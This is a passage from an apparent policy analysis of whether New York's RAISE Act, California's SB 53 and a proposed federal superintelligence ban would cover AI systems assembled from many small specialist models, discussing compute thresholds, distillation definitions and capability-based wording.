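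The old clause might not have covered narrow specialists anyway. The bill that the New York State Senate considered in 2025 defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, another law firm's summary of the version signed that December, has similar wording. A chest-scan specialist may match its teacher at reading chest scans, but it has few of the teacher's other abilities.

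A lawyer might argue that a composite is itself one model, because the amended Act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system". The composite would still have to exceed the computing threshold to be covered, and the definition contains no rule for adding up separate training runs. Even with such a rule, a composite of small specialists could stay well below the threshold. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 10²² operations, so training 1,000 of them takes about 10²⁵, a tenth of the threshold.

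Specialists fine-tuned from a frontier model are a harder case. The Act counts the original training run as well as later changes, so these specialists would pass the computing threshold. But people could disagree about whether a model fine-tuned for one job is still designed to be general.

The Act would still cover the general model that the developer withholds. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to assess catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally and send summaries to the state. It has to publish a report on a new frontier model only when it makes the model available to others, so a developer that released only small specialists might never have to publish one. The Act would not cover the composite that customers assemble from those specialists. If a customer used someone else's frontier model as the planner, the duties would fall on the company that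 trained the model, not on the customer.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model the same way, according to Cooley, so a composite of small specialists would probably fall outside that law too.

According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, the proposed federal ban on superintelligence would prohibit any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also prohibit systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions apply to systems, and neither mentions model size or training compute, so the ban would cover a capable enough composite even if all its parts were tiny.

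The bill's wording on modification might even cover a full catalogue of specialists that lacked only a planner, since adding an open one could be easy. It is unclear from the summary whether the law would then hold the specialists' developer or the person who added the planner responsible. The difference matters because the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported in September that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Any definition based on what a system can do runs this risk, because wording broad enough to cover a dangerous composite may also cover ordinary products. A computing threshold is much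 easier to apply, but developers can stay under it by building many small models. A law could instead place duties on whoever runs a composite that exceeds some tested level of ability, but regulators would first need reliable tests for whole systems.
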